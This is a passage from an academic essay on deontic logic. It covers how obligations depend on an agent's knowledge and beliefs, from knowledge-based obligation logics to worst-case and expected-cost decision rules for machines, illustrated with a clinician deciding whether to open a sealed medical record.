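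In the smart speaker example, which is less conspicuous, the user wants the device to protect privacy and also to report grave threats to society. Liao and colleagues leave obligations unranked, but they define protecting privacy as contrary to reporting a threat, and not the reverse. The privacy argument therefore defeats the reporting argument, and nothing defeats the privacy argument. When Jiminy uses only the user's norms, privacy takes priority, although the user never said that it mattered more.

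## The view that obligations depend on what the agent knows

On the views discussed so far, a duty applies when the condition of its norm is true, and ignorance matters only because it can stop an agent from working out which duties she has. But a doctor who doesn't know that her neighbour has fallen ill does nothing wrong by staying at home, and it seems odd to say she is neglecting a duty. Perhaps she has no duty until she learns of the illness. If so, the clinician who doesn't know whether access to the sealed record is cleared may not yet have both of her duties.

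*The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006) builds a logic on this idea. In one example, Uma, a physician, has no obligation to treat her sick neighbour until his daughter tells her he is ill. In another, Uma is about to inject a hospital patient with the drug that usually works best for his condition, but he is allergic to it and should have a different one. Uma doesn't know this, but a nurse does. Because the nurse also knows what Uma is about to do, she has a duty to tell her.

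### From events to obligations

The logic needs a way to represent what has happened, what each person has seen of it, and which outcomes are better. Pacuit and colleagues use the following parts:

- **Events.** Sam vomits, Ann tells Uma that he is ill, Uma treats him or offers to, or a clock ticks and nothing else happens.
- **Global histories.** A global history is a complete sequence of events, including future ones. The model contains only histories that could happen. Ann is truthful, so in every history that contains her message, Sam has already vomited.
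- **Local histories.** An agent's local history consists of the events she has observed so far, with a bare clock tick in place of each event she missed. Uma observes Ann's message but not Sam's vomiting.
- **Knowledge.** An agent knows whatever is true in every global history that fits her local history. Ann's message therefore gives Uma knowledge of something she never saw.
- **Values.** Each global history has a number, and higher is better. Only the order matters, and Pacuit and colleagues leave it to ethicists or courts to justify it.

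In Uma's case, a history has value 2 if Sam stays well and she leaves him alone. It has value 1 if he falls ill and she treats him, or if he stays well and she embarrasses herself by offering treatment. It has value 0 if he falls ill and she never treats him.

An act is good at a given moment if every best continuation of the history so far contains it. An agent has an obligation to perform an act if she is the only one who can perform it and she knows that it is good. If G(a) means "act a is good" and Kᵢ means "agent i knows that", then the obligation is Kᵢ G(a).

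Before Ann's message, Uma's situation looks like this:

```
Uma has observed nothing unusual
├── Sam is ill
│   ├── she treats him             1   best if he is ill
│   └── she never treats him       0
└── Sam is well
    ├── she offers him treatment   1
    └── she leaves him alone       2   best if he is well
```

Suppose that Sam is in fact ill. Treating him is then good, because the best continuations all contain it. But Uma cannot rule out the lower half of the tree, where the best continuations contain no treatment. She therefore doesn't know that treating him is good, and she has no obligation. Ann's message eliminates the lower half:

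```
Ann has told Uma that Sam is ill
└── Sam is ill
    ├── she treats him             1   best
    └── she never treats him       0
```

Uma now has an obligation to treat Sam, because every best continuation of every history she considers possible includes treating him. His health and the values are the same as before. Since the values don't penalise delay, strictly, she only has to treat him at some point, not necessarily at the next clock tick.

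The definition compares acts separately in each possible circumstance. Pacuit and colleagues explain why with an example about exercise. Suppose everyone is better off exercising, but a lazy rich person is still better off than a poor person who exercises. Some outcomes of laziness are then better than some outcomes of exercise, but someone who doesn't know whether she is rich should still exercise, because exercising makes her better off whether she is rich or poor.

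Ann's duty to tell Uma follows from the same definition. Ann knows that Sam is ill, so she knows that every best continuation includes his treatment. If Uma treats people only when she knows they are ill, every best continuation also includes a message from Ann. But if there were histories in which Uma offered treatment on a lucky guess, Sam would do just as well in them without the message, and Ann would have no duty to send it. Pacuit and colleagues exclude such histories by assuming "common knowledge of ethicality", which means that all the agents value histories as society does, all know this about each other, all know that they know it, and so on.

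### Absolute and default obligations

When an agent learns something, fewer histories remain possible for her. A claim about all the histories in a set can become true when the set shrinks but cannot become false. Learning can therefore create an obligation like Uma's duty to Sam but never cancel one. Pacuit and colleagues call such obligations absolute.

Yet once Rebecca mentions the allergy, Uma has no obligation to inject the usual drug. This is because she never had an absolute obligation to inject it. She couldn't rule out an allergy, so she didn't know that it was good for this patient.

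Pacuit and colleagues order histories by plausibility to describe the obligation the agent did have. An agent justifiably believes whatever is true in the most plausible histories that fit her observations. She has a default obligation to perform an act if she justifiably believes it is good.

| | Usual drug | Alternative drug |
|---|---|---|
| No allergy (more plausible) | Better | Worse |
| Allergy (less plausible) | Worse | Better |

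At first only the top row counts, and Uma has a default obligation to inject the usual drug. Rebecca's message eliminates that row, leaving Uma with an obligation to inject the alternative. Horty's defaults can also be overridden by something stronger, but he ranks reasons by their importance, while the ordering here ranks possible courses of events by how likely they seem.

### How new information changes an obligation

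*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) adds an operator for change to a logic of this type. Its formula ⊙ᵢ(A | B) is true if A holds in all the best situations among those where B holds and which agent i cannot tell apart from the actual one. The version without a condition is ⊙ᵢ(A). The new operator [e] means "after event e". Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and may change some facts.

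In their version of the story, Ann shouts in the street that her father, Sam, is ill. Situations in which Sam is well rank highest, then those in which he is ill and treated, then those in which he is ill and untreated. Before the announcement, the best situations are those in which he is well. He is treated in some of these and not in others, so Uma has no obligation either way. The announcement is truthful, so its precondition is that Sam is ill, and it removes the situations in which he is well. The best remaining situations are those in which Uma treats him, so she is now obliged to do so. If e is the announcement, ⊙(treat) is false and [e]⊙(treat) is true.

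Events that change facts can cancel obligations as well as create them. Driss has promised a friend that he will be at a party on time, but on the way he sees a car accident. The situations without an accident, in which keeping the promise was best, no longer exist. In the best remaining situations, he helps the people in the car. The ranking stays the same, but it now applies to different situations.

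The two papers use "absolute" differently. For Grossi and colleagues, an absolute obligation is what an agent ought to do given her present information, even if further information would cancel it. They use "safe" for an obligation that no true information can defeat, which is closer to what Pacuit and colleagues call absolute. Grossi and colleagues also define an all-things-considered obligation as one the agent would have if she learned every relevant fact that is already settled. In their example, a president knows there is a world war but not that an enemy has invaded her country by land. She has an all-things-considered obligation to send the army, although she has no obligation to do so given her present information.

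### The sealed record when nobody knows whether access is cleared

Suppose the clinician knows that the prescription is risky (t) but does not know whether c is true. The simplest way to make her duties depend on knowledge is to say that each norm binds her only once she knows that its condition holds. Only the duty to open the record is then in force. If the patient has refused consent, the conflict goes unnoticed, and on this account the clinician violates no obligation by opening the record.

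The definition of Pacuit and colleagues handles the case with more care, because it takes both possibilities into account.

| | She opens the record | She leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|
| c is true | Breaks neither norm | Breaks the safety norm |
| c is false | Breaks the privacy norm | Breaks the safety norm |

If c is true, opening the record is best. If c is false, the best action depends on which breach is worse. If ignoring the danger is worse, opening the record is best whether or not c is true, so the clinician has an obligation to open it even without knowing about c. If invading the patient's privacy is worse, opening the record is best when c is true and leaving it shut is best when c is false. She doesn't know whether c is true, so neither duty is in force. The same is true if the two breaches are equally bad.

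On this definition the clinician can never have conflicting obligations, even if she knows that c is false. A conflict would require every best continuation to include both opening the record and leaving it shut. No continuation can include both, and there is always at least one best continuation, so axiom D holds here too. The conflict disappears because whoever assigned the values has already decided which breach is worse, or that they are equally bad. If the missing information is a priority between safety and privacy, the definition cannot supply it.

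Default obligations give the clinician more guidance. Suppose that invading privacy is worse but refusals are rare, so access is cleared in the most plausible histories. She then has a default obligation to open the record, which news of a refusal would cancel. If access is not cleared in the most plausible histories, she has a default obligation to leave the record shut. A programmer who chooses between these plausibility orderings makes the same decision as one who chooses whether to apply the closed-world assumption to c.

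The logic of Grossi and colleagues can give a stranger result, because it bases obligations on the best of all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. If we rank situations by the norms they break, the best is the one in which access is cleared and the clinician opens the record. She therefore ought to open it, even if invading privacy is much worse than ignoring the danger. This is wishful thinking, since her duty comes from the situation she would most like to be in. Similarly, the president, who doesn't know whether her country is involved in the war, ought to see to it that it is not, although it already is.

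If the clinician learns that the patient has refused, this rules out the situations with clearance, and her duty to open the record becomes a duty to leave it shut. Leaving it shut was her all-things-considered obligation from the start, so the logic can at least express that her duty before learning of the refusal differs from the one she would have with full information. A modeller could avoid the wishful result by ranking "cleared and opened" equal to "not cleared and left shut", but this would imply that nothing is lost when the record stays shut, although the drug is equally dangerous in both cases.

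Libal, Pascucci and colleagues (2020), in *A Bimodal Simulation of Defeasibility in the Normative Domain*, let a norm apply because the agent doesn't know something. One of their rules forbids people to enclose their land unless animals live there, and the prohibition applies as long as the agent doesn't know of any animals. A privacy norm in this style works like the `not c` rule in answer set programming, so both of the clinician's duties apply and conflict, even if the patient would gladly consent.

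A rulebook that produces this contradiction is incoherent under Libal and colleagues' definition. Their test covers every combination of known and unknown facts, so a designer could find the problem before anyone uses the software with patients. This formulation seems the safest for a machine, since under the simplest one the machine would open records just because nobody had told it about a refusal.

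### Escaping duties by not looking

If obligations depend on knowledge, an agent can avoid them by staying ignorant. Uma could stop answering the door when she sees Ann coming. A hospital could disconnect its prescribing software from the register of refusals, and under the simplest version of this view the software would then never have a duty to leave a record shut. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the agent is to blame for it, and most people don't accept culpable ignorance as a full excuse.

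On another view, the duty exists whatever the agent knows, but ignorance can excuse an agent who fails to fulfil it. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) takes this approach. Doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but we should excuse them if they don't know how. We can also refuse the excuse, as we presumably would for the hospital that disconnected the register. This account explains why Sam has missed something he was owed, regardless of what Uma knew. Its drawback is that the clinician may have duties she cannot discover, and a machine cannot act on such duties.

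A defender of knowledge-based obligation can reply that Uma's fault came earlier, when she ignored the doorbell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* distinguishes direct blame, which requires the agent to be aware of what she is doing, from blame that derives from an earlier fault, such as culpable ignorance. On this view, Uma is to blame for ignoring the doorbell, and only derivatively for not treating a man she had no reason to think was ill. But this reply works only if she had a duty to answer the door, so the defender needs duties about information, either for other people to tell her or for her to find out.

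### Duties to tell

The logic already provides duties to tell, but they have gaps. Rebecca has such a duty only if she knows both about the allergy and what Uma is about to do. A clerk with a signed refusal on his desk has no duty to warn the clinician if he doesn't know that she is about to open the record.

When several people could pass on the information, it may be that none of them individually has a duty to. Pacuit and colleagues discuss the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to the account they use, at least 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, and some 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. Later research has disputed this account, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. In the best histories somebody calls the police, but it doesn't have to be any particular neighbour. The neighbours as a group ought to act, although none of them has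 even a default obligation to call. Three nurses who all know about an allergy could be in the same position, so a hospital would do well to make one of them responsible for reporting it.

### Duties to find out

Duties to find out are harder to derive. Suppose Uma loses nothing by knocking on Sam's door, and she treats people only when she knows they are ill. If Sam is ill, every best continuation includes a knock. If he is well, not knocking is just as good. Uma doesn't know whether he is ill, so she doesn't know that every best continuation includes a knock. By the definition of Pacuit and colleagues, she therefore has no obligation to knock. This gap is serious because people who don't know what they would find are the ones who most need to look.

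Pacuit and colleagues recognise that an agent can have a duty to be informed. In another of their examples, a patient called Mary has a heart attack in hospital. The hospital cannot plead ignorance, because it is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times. But Pacuit and colleagues leave this case out of their formal analysis because they treat it as a matter of designing procedures and incentives that keep the staff informed.

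A duty to find out seems to derive from other duties. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of checking that nobody is standing behind your car before you reverse. You ought to look because you ought not to hurt anyone. Holly Smith argued in 2014 that this derivation fails if duties depend on what the agent believes. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, sets out Smith's argument and replies to it.

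Smith's example is Claire, a manager who has to lay off an employee. Justice is best served if she lays off the person she believes to be least productive. If she doesn't know who that is, the second-best option is to lay off the most recent recruit, Max. If Claire finds out who is least productive, she will have a duty to lay off that person, and if she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. Either way, she will do her duty. The first duty may be weightier, but Smith denies that we ought to create weightier duties for ourselves. For example, Devon can promise to look after one friend's cat or another friend's goldfish, and each friend could easily find someone else. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, but that gives him no reason to make that promise instead of the other. Smith concludes that breaking a promise counts against an agent but that keeping one doesn't count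 in the agent's favor. If the same is true of duties that we create by learning something, Claire gains nothing by finding out.

Swenson accepts this account of promises but denies that Claire's case is parallel. He thinks a moral norm sets an ideal and a rule for coming as close as possible when the ideal is out of reach. An employer who cannot afford a living wage but pays as close to it as she can does nothing wrong, though something about it is still regrettable. Laying off Max in ignorance is likewise second best, while Devon doesn't fall short of any ideal by choosing the goldfish. The reply is persuasive, and it fits the sealed record. Even if the clinician ought to leave it shut while she doesn't know whether she may open it, she would do better to find out. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, prefers to measure the moral importance of information with decision theory.

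Claire, however, believes that finding out would help. A clinician who assumes that every patient consents has no such belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two views on when such people are to blame. Volitionists blame an ignorant person only if she realised that she ought to find out more. Attributionists blame her whenever her ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The attributionist view seems right about a careless clinician, but it is hard to apply to software, which may have no moral concern at all. On the volitionist view, software with no instruction to check would never be at fault.

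The practical solution is to write the duty to find out as a norm whose condition the agent already knows. The hospital could add the rule "if you are about to prescribe a drug that may interact dangerously, check whether access to the record is cleared", or O(check | t). The clinician knows t, so the rule binds her whether or not she knows c, and she can no longer avoid a duty by not checking. In the model of Pacuit and colleagues, we could do this by giving a lower value to every history in which she skips the check, including those where the check would have told her nothing new.

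Such a rule has to be specific. The Routledge Encyclopedia points out that a duty to question all our beliefs is poor advice, and that a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree is too vague to help. A rule that states which fact to check avoids both problems, but it covers only facts that its writers thought of. Another rule may also forbid the check, or the check may find nothing because nobody asked the patient before he lost consciousness. In the second case, the clinician has fulfilled the duty to find out, but she still has to decide whether to open the record without knowing whether she may.

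## The view that a machine should choose on what it believes

A clinician who has checked the register and found no entry has done what the hospital asked of her, but she still has to choose whether to open the record, as would software in her place. Many philosophers therefore distinguish two senses of "ought". What an agent objectively ought to do depends on all the facts, including those she doesn't know, while what she subjectively ought to do depends on her beliefs or evidence. Before anyone tells Uma that her neighbour is ill, she objectively ought to treat him, but subjectively she may go about her day.

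### Three drugs and two mine shafts

An agent who lacks information should not always do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson 1991) gives a counterexample. A doctor has three drugs for one patient. One is certain to cure him partially. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She clearly ought to give him the partial cure, even though she knows it is not the best choice in light of all the facts. A doctor who always gave the drug most likely to be best would never choose the safe one, and she would kill patients about as often as she cured them.

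The British philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar case about miners, which he credited to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten drown |
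| Block shaft B | All ten drown | All ten live |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live |

Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, point out that this verdict conflicts with an argument that looks valid:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B.
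3. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
4. So the rescuers ought to block shaft A, or they ought to block shaft B.

The argument uses detachment. Wherever the miners are, one of the conditionals has a true condition, so an obligation to block the shaft they are in seems to follow. A rule-based machine makes the same inference whenever it applies a conditional norm, so this puzzle about the English word "ought" matters to programmers.

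### Objectivists, subjectivists and advisers

Objectivists hold that an agent ought to do what is best "in light of all the facts, known and unknown". They accept the argument and deny that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. One objection is that nobody deliberating has all the facts. The British philosopher G. E. Moore replied in 1912 that we can be justified in asserting something false if it was very probably true, so an agent could go by what is probably best. But this would not lead the rescuers to block neither shaft, because they are certain that another option is better.

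Kolodny and MacFarlane add the example of a driver approaching a blind junction on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do in light of all the facts, but she still ought not to do it. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, the answer would be different, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard explains that objective oughts reflect only how the options rank, while a decision under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse one option is than another.

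Objectivism also has supporters in machine ethics. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot caring for three patients. It receives their requests but isn't told how urgent they are, because patients who could mark their own requests as urgent would be tempted to do so every time. Baum and colleagues want moral principles to settle what the robot ought to do "irrespectively of the agent's information". This is a sensible standard for judging the robot, since law and custom don't depend on what its designers let it know. But the robot also needs a way to choose between two requests of unknown urgency.

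Subjectivists hold that an agent ought to do what is best given what she knows at the time. They accept that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft and deny that both conditionals are true. At most, the rescuers ought to block shaft A if they know that the miners are there. This view has difficulty explaining advice. Suppose an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" refers to the rescuers' evidence, the adviser is wrong, and he presumably knows it. A subjectivist can reply that the rescuers gain new evidence by hearing him, which makes his advice true. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this doesn't explain why he seems to disagree with what the rescuers have just said. The reply also fails if the rescuers have good reason to distrust him and so learn nothing from him.

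The usual compromise is that the rescuers are right about the subjective ought and the adviser about the objective one. But then they don't really disagree, which is odd. Two senses of "ought" may also not be enough. Another adviser might not know where the miners are but understand how the water will flow. She knows that leaving both shafts open would drown all ten miners if they are in shaft B, while blocking shaft A would save nine wherever they are. She says the rescuers ought to block shaft A. This is not what they objectively ought to do, because wherever the miners are, some other option is better. It isn't what they subjectively ought to do either, because they know nothing about the water. Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion of oughts".

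Having a different "ought" for each body of information is less of a problem for a programmer than for a linguist. A program can label a verdict with whose information it depends on, just as it can label a duty with the party that imposes it. The log entries "leave the record shut, given the register at noon" and "open the record, given the form found at one o'clock" do not contradict each other, because they depend on different information.

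Kolodny and MacFarlane instead give up *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring B from "if A, then B" and A, for conditionals of this kind. On their account, "ought" is always relative to a body of information, and "if the miners are in shaft A" temporarily adds a supposition to that information. Both conditionals are then true, but the rescuers cannot infer an obligation from either until they find out where the miners are. In *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, Willer offers a solution that keeps modus ponens, and in *What we know and what to do*, Charlow (2013) argues that rejecting the rule is beside the point. Boylan, in *Miners and modals*, finds the same puzzle in statements about what should be the case given the evidence, and argues for a solution based on probability. Caso (2026) continues the debate in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*.

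Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, defends the subjectivist verdict by asking how the decision looks afterwards. If the rescuers block shaft A on a guess and all ten miners live, the rescuers should still admit that they took an irresponsible risk. By contrast, Oedipus, who tried on the best available evidence to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, judges that he acted wrongly when he learns that he did both. Hindsight changes the verdict on Oedipus but not on the rescuers, and Andrić does not resolve this tension. He suggests that "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" is true only as a claim about what would be the best thing to happen.

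If the clinician opens the record on a guess and the patient turns out to have consented, she was lucky, like the rescuers who saved all ten. If she relies on a signed consent form that turns out to be forged, she is closer to Oedipus. She had good reason to think she was respecting the patient's wishes, but she still read a record he wanted to keep closed.

### Choosing by the worst case

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, include both oughts in one system. "Doxastic" means "concerning belief". They start from a small part of minimal deontic logic, which allows conflicts because it never combines duties. In their version, the content of a duty cannot contain "and" or "or". O(r) and F(r) are formulas, but O(r ∧ q) and O(r ∨ q) are not, so the language cannot express the derivations of deontic explosion. This restriction comes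 partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy in which each command has a single goal.

Because the logic is this simple, it has no formula for Smith's duty to fight or do civilian service, or for a hospital rule to open the record or phone the pharmacist. A programmer would have to introduce a new symbol for "she opens the record or phones" and state separately how it relates to the two acts.

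The conditions of norms can be more complex and can mention beliefs. B(c) means that the agent believes c, and she considers c possible if she doesn't believe ¬c. The logic assumes that her beliefs are consistent and that she always knows what she does and doesn't believe, though her beliefs may be false. Engesser and Ciabattoni admit that such perfect self-knowledge is controversial, but they think it reasonable for a machine that can inspect its stored beliefs. The notation separates two similar rules, as the two negations of answer set programming do. One rule requires a car to stay in its lane if it believes that a cyclist is on its right, and the other requires this if it cannot rule out that one is. When the car has no information about cyclists, only the second rule applies.

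To choose an act, the procedure is as follows:

1. The designer gives each norm a weight, which is a positive whole number.
2. For each option, the program considers every situation compatible with the agent's beliefs and adds up the weights of the norms that the option would violate there.
3. The subjective cost of the option is the highest of these totals.
4. The agent subjectively ought to take an option with the lowest subjective cost.

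The objective cost of an option is the total weight of the norms it violates in the actual situation. Suppose a car detects an ambulance behind it but lacks information on whether a cyclist is on its right. The norm to make way for the ambulance has weight 1, and the norm against moving into a cyclist's path has weight 2. Moving over could violate the norm of weight 2, while staying put violates the norm of weight 1, so the car stays. If there is no cyclist, it objectively ought to have moved over.

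The sealed-record case has the same structure. Let the prohibition F(r | ¬c) have weight 2, and suppose the clinician knows t but not c. The duty O(r | t) has weight 1 in one version and weight 3 in the other.

| Option | Cost if c is true | Cost if c is false | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the record | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it shut, if the duty to open has weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it shut, if the duty to open has weight 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

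With weight 1 she leaves the record shut. If access was cleared, she objectively ought to have opened it, since doing so would have broken no norm. If access was not cleared, she has done what she ought in both senses. With weight 3 she opens the record, which is objectively best whether or not access is cleared. The definition of Pacuit and colleagues gave her no obligation either way when privacy mattered more than safety and she did not know c. The worst-case rule, by contrast, always selects at least one option, which is useful for a machine that has to act.

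Leaving the record shut carries the same loss whatever the patient wants, and the worst result of opening it is that access was not cleared. The clinician therefore compares the same two numbers as she would if she knew that the patient had refused. In this case, the worst-case rule treats unknown clearance as absent, just as the closed-world assumption does. It is better than that assumption in one respect, because its result doesn't depend on whether the hospital keeps a register of clearances or of refusals. If the norm is F(r | b), where b means that access is barred, a clinician with no information still considers b possible, and opening the record still risks a loss of 2.

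The same method covers some uncertainty about the norms themselves. If the clinician has heard of a privacy rule but cannot confirm that it exists, then in the worst case, opening the record violates it. However, the designer must have listed and weighted the rule, so the method cannot help with an exception that nobody thought of. Weights also handle duties that arise from a violation. If the hospital requires staff who have opened an uncleared record to tell the patient, opening it and keeping quiet ranks worse than opening it and telling the patient, whatever positive weights the designer chooses.

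### Norms about the agent's own beliefs

Subjective and objective costs can differ because the norms' conditions are facts the agent may not know. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the costs are always equal under two requirements. The first is that the norms be "local", which mainly means that their conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs, and that she have a definite belief about whether each norm exists. The second is that her beliefs be true, although she need not have a belief about everything. When both requirements are met, an option that is best given her beliefs is also best given all the facts.

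Local norms also make the calculation easier to automate. In a satisfiability problem, a solver tries to assign true or false to each variable so that every formula in a list is true. Weighted partial MaxSAT divides the list into hard formulas, which a solution must satisfy, and soft formulas, which it may break for a set penalty. For each norm n, Engesser and Ciabattoni introduce a variable zₙ, a hard formula that makes zₙ true exactly when the agent's act violates n, and a soft formula ¬zₙ whose penalty is the weight of n. The solution with the lowest total penalty then describes an act with the lowest total weight of violated norms.

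The translation takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving the resulting problem can still be slow, although good solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, and they prove it correct only for local norms. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the original sealed-record norms when c is unknown, though with two options a program can compare the costs in the table.

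To make the hospital's norms local in the style that Engesser and Ciabattoni use for the car, we can restate them like this:

- O(r | B(t) ∧ B(c)), with weight 1: open the record if you believe that the prescription is risky and that access is cleared.
- F(r | ¬B(c)), with weight 2: don't open the record if you don't believe that access is cleared.

Suppose again that the clinician knows t and has no belief about c. The duty's condition is false, so its z is false whatever she does. The prohibition's condition is true, so its z is true exactly when she opens the record. The solver therefore makes r false. Leaving the record shut has a subjective and objective cost of 0, even if the patient signed a consent form yesterday.

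The clinician has now violated nothing, but nobody has checked whether the drug is safe for the patient. Under the original norms she also left the record shut, but with a penalty of 1, which the software could have logged as an unmet duty and passed on to someone able to investigate. The restated norms leave nothing to log. They also hide real conflicts. If the patient has refused consent and the clinician knows it, leaving the record shut again carries a penalty of 0, although the drug is no less dangerous. The two oughts agree here only because the new norms no longer depend on the facts she doesn't know.

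In the car example, Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that norms with mutually exclusive conditions never need a priority between them. This helps in traffic, where a car that cannot rule out a cyclist can usually wait a moment before making way, but a clinician who is about to prescribe may not get another chance to check.

The problem comes from adding c to the duty, which isn't necessary to make the norms local. The hospital could instead adopt O(r | B(t)) and F(r | ¬B(c)), which are also local. When c is unknown, leaving the record shut then carries a penalty of 1 and opening it a penalty of 2, both subjectively and objectively. The clinician still leaves the record shut, and her duty to check still applies. The meaning of the prohibition changes, because she now violates it if she opens the record without believing that access is cleared, even if it is. This seems a reasonable privacy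 rule, since a patient who has consented can still object to staff who read his record without finding out whether he had.

### Averages instead of worst cases

The worst-case rule does not account for how likely each situation is. Suppose the probability of c, that access is cleared, is q. Opening the record carries a loss of 2 if access is not cleared and no loss if it is, so its expected loss (the average weighted by probability) is 2(1 − q). If the duty to open has weight 1, leaving the record shut carries a loss of 1. Opening is therefore better on average when q is greater than one half.

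The rules can give very different results over many patients. Suppose a hospital has a hundred such cases, and access is in fact cleared in ninety of them.

| Policy | Records opened | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst case | 0 | 100 |
| Minimise the expected cost | 100 | 20 |
| Know c in every case | 90 | 10 |

The worst-case rule also gives the wrong answer in the mud puddle case. When each option can violate at most one norm, the rule's choice depends only on the order of the weights, so the clinician leaves the record shut whether privacy has weight 2 or weight 2,000. A driver who minimises the worst case slows down for a possible puddle just as she does for a possible car, if she dislikes splashing through a puddle even slightly more than slowing down. Minimising expected cost makes the choice depend on the size of the difference, as Gibbard said it should.

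In the miners case, both rules recommend blocking neither shaft when the miners are equally likely to be in either one. If the probability that they are in shaft A is 0.95, blocking A saves 9.5 lives on average and blocking neither saves nine, but the worst-case rule still recommends blocking neither.

Engesser and Ciabattoni choose the worst case because they consider it unrealistic to expect the best and see no justification for averaging over situations that may not be equally likely. Their objection to averaging is somewhat convincing in the sealed-record case. A hospital may know how many of its patients consent, but patients with no entry in the register may differ from the rest. Some may have left the form blank because they were reluctant to sign it.

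However, the worst-case rule still depends on probabilities. A designer has to decide how likely it must be that access is cleared before the software believes it. If the threshold is 0.95, the software will open a record at a probability of 0.96 and leave it shut at 0.94. The threshold then affects the decision much as an explicit probability would, but it is harder to see and criticise.

In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) builds a logic on average desirability. Each possible situation has a number for how desirable it is. The agent imagines performing each available action and, for each one, averages these numbers over the situations she could not then tell apart. An action is obligatory if no alternative has a higher average.

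Cignarale's model of the miners has six situations, since the miners may be in either shaft and the rescuers may save ten, nine or none of them. A situation's desirability is the number of lives saved in it. Blocking shaft A saves ten miners if they are in A and none if they are in B, so the average is 5. Blocking shaft B has the same average. Blocking neither shaft saves nine miners wherever they are, so the average is 9 and the rescuers ought to block neither.

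The logic also explains how advice can change what someone ought to do. In another of Cignarale's examples, Alice must treat a patient with one of two drugs. The stronger drug nearly always works, but an allergy would make it useless. The weaker one works in 40 per cent of patients, whether or not they have the allergy. Alice doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, so the stronger drug has an average value of 50 for her and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that he is allergic. For her, the stronger drug has a value of 0 and the weaker one 40, so she ought to tell Alice about the allergy. Alice will then be obliged to give the weaker drug.

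Alice's average of 50 assumes the allergy is as likely as not, because the logic treats all the situations an agent considers possible as equally likely. Cignarale leaves other probabilities for future work. Assuming equal likelihood can make the verdict depend on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Suppose the clinician's duty to protect privacy has a weight of 2 and her duty to open the record has a weight of 1. If she distinguishes only "cleared" and "not cleared", the expected weight of the duties she violates is 1 whether she opens the record or leaves it shut. If she divides "cleared" into "cleared by consent" and "cleared by an emergency", there are three possibilities, and the expected weight for opening falls to two thirds. She now ought to open the record, although she has learned nothing about the patient.

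Because the two options tie and no alternative is better, the logic makes both obligatory, so the clinician again ought to open the record and ought to leave it shut. Cignarale accepts that ties can produce several obligations, often conflicting ones, and does not try to resolve the conflicts. But a clinician whose options are equally good would normally conclude that she may do either.

Robot designers were already minimising expected violations in 2018. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot can suspend a norm for one time step, incurring a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and it plans to keep the expected total penalty low. Penalties at later steps are slightly discounted. In one test, there is broken glass on the floor, and vacuuming it up would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. A person in the next room has a one in eight chance of walking in at each step, and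 an injury to a human carries a penalty of 40,000. Even one step of delay therefore has an expected penalty of 5,001, including 1 for the dirty floor, so the robot vacuums up the glass. If the chance had been one in a thousand, the expected penalty for one step of delay would have been 41, less than the penalty for damaging the robot.

In another test the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Interrupting the call and then leaving the glass where it is has an expected cost of 103.96, which is less than the cost of the damage, so the robot interrupts.

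Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows the probability of every result of every action and can see the current state of the house. They leave partly observable settings, such as the clinician's, to later work. Their method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which would be a serious obstacle for a hospital with hundreds of them.

### Limits on averaging

Baum and colleagues object to basing such decisions on expected utility alone. Suppose their hospital robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate him, but not to reach its charging station afterwards. If other patients will probably need resuscitation later, the robot might maximise expected utility by leaving this one to die and going to recharge. Baum and colleagues think it ought to stay, and that people who saw it leave would stop trusting it. They therefore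 want explicit principles that rule out some acts before the robot compares expected utilities.

The clinician's patients could make a similar complaint. With weights 1 and 2, software that minimises expected cost opens a record as soon as clearance is slightly more likely than not. If the probability of clearance is 0.6, about four in ten of the records it opens will be ones it was not cleared to open. If a designer raises the weight of privacy to 20, the software opens a record only when the probability of clearance is above 0.95. This answers much of the complaint, because the problem seemed to be that privacy counted for too little.

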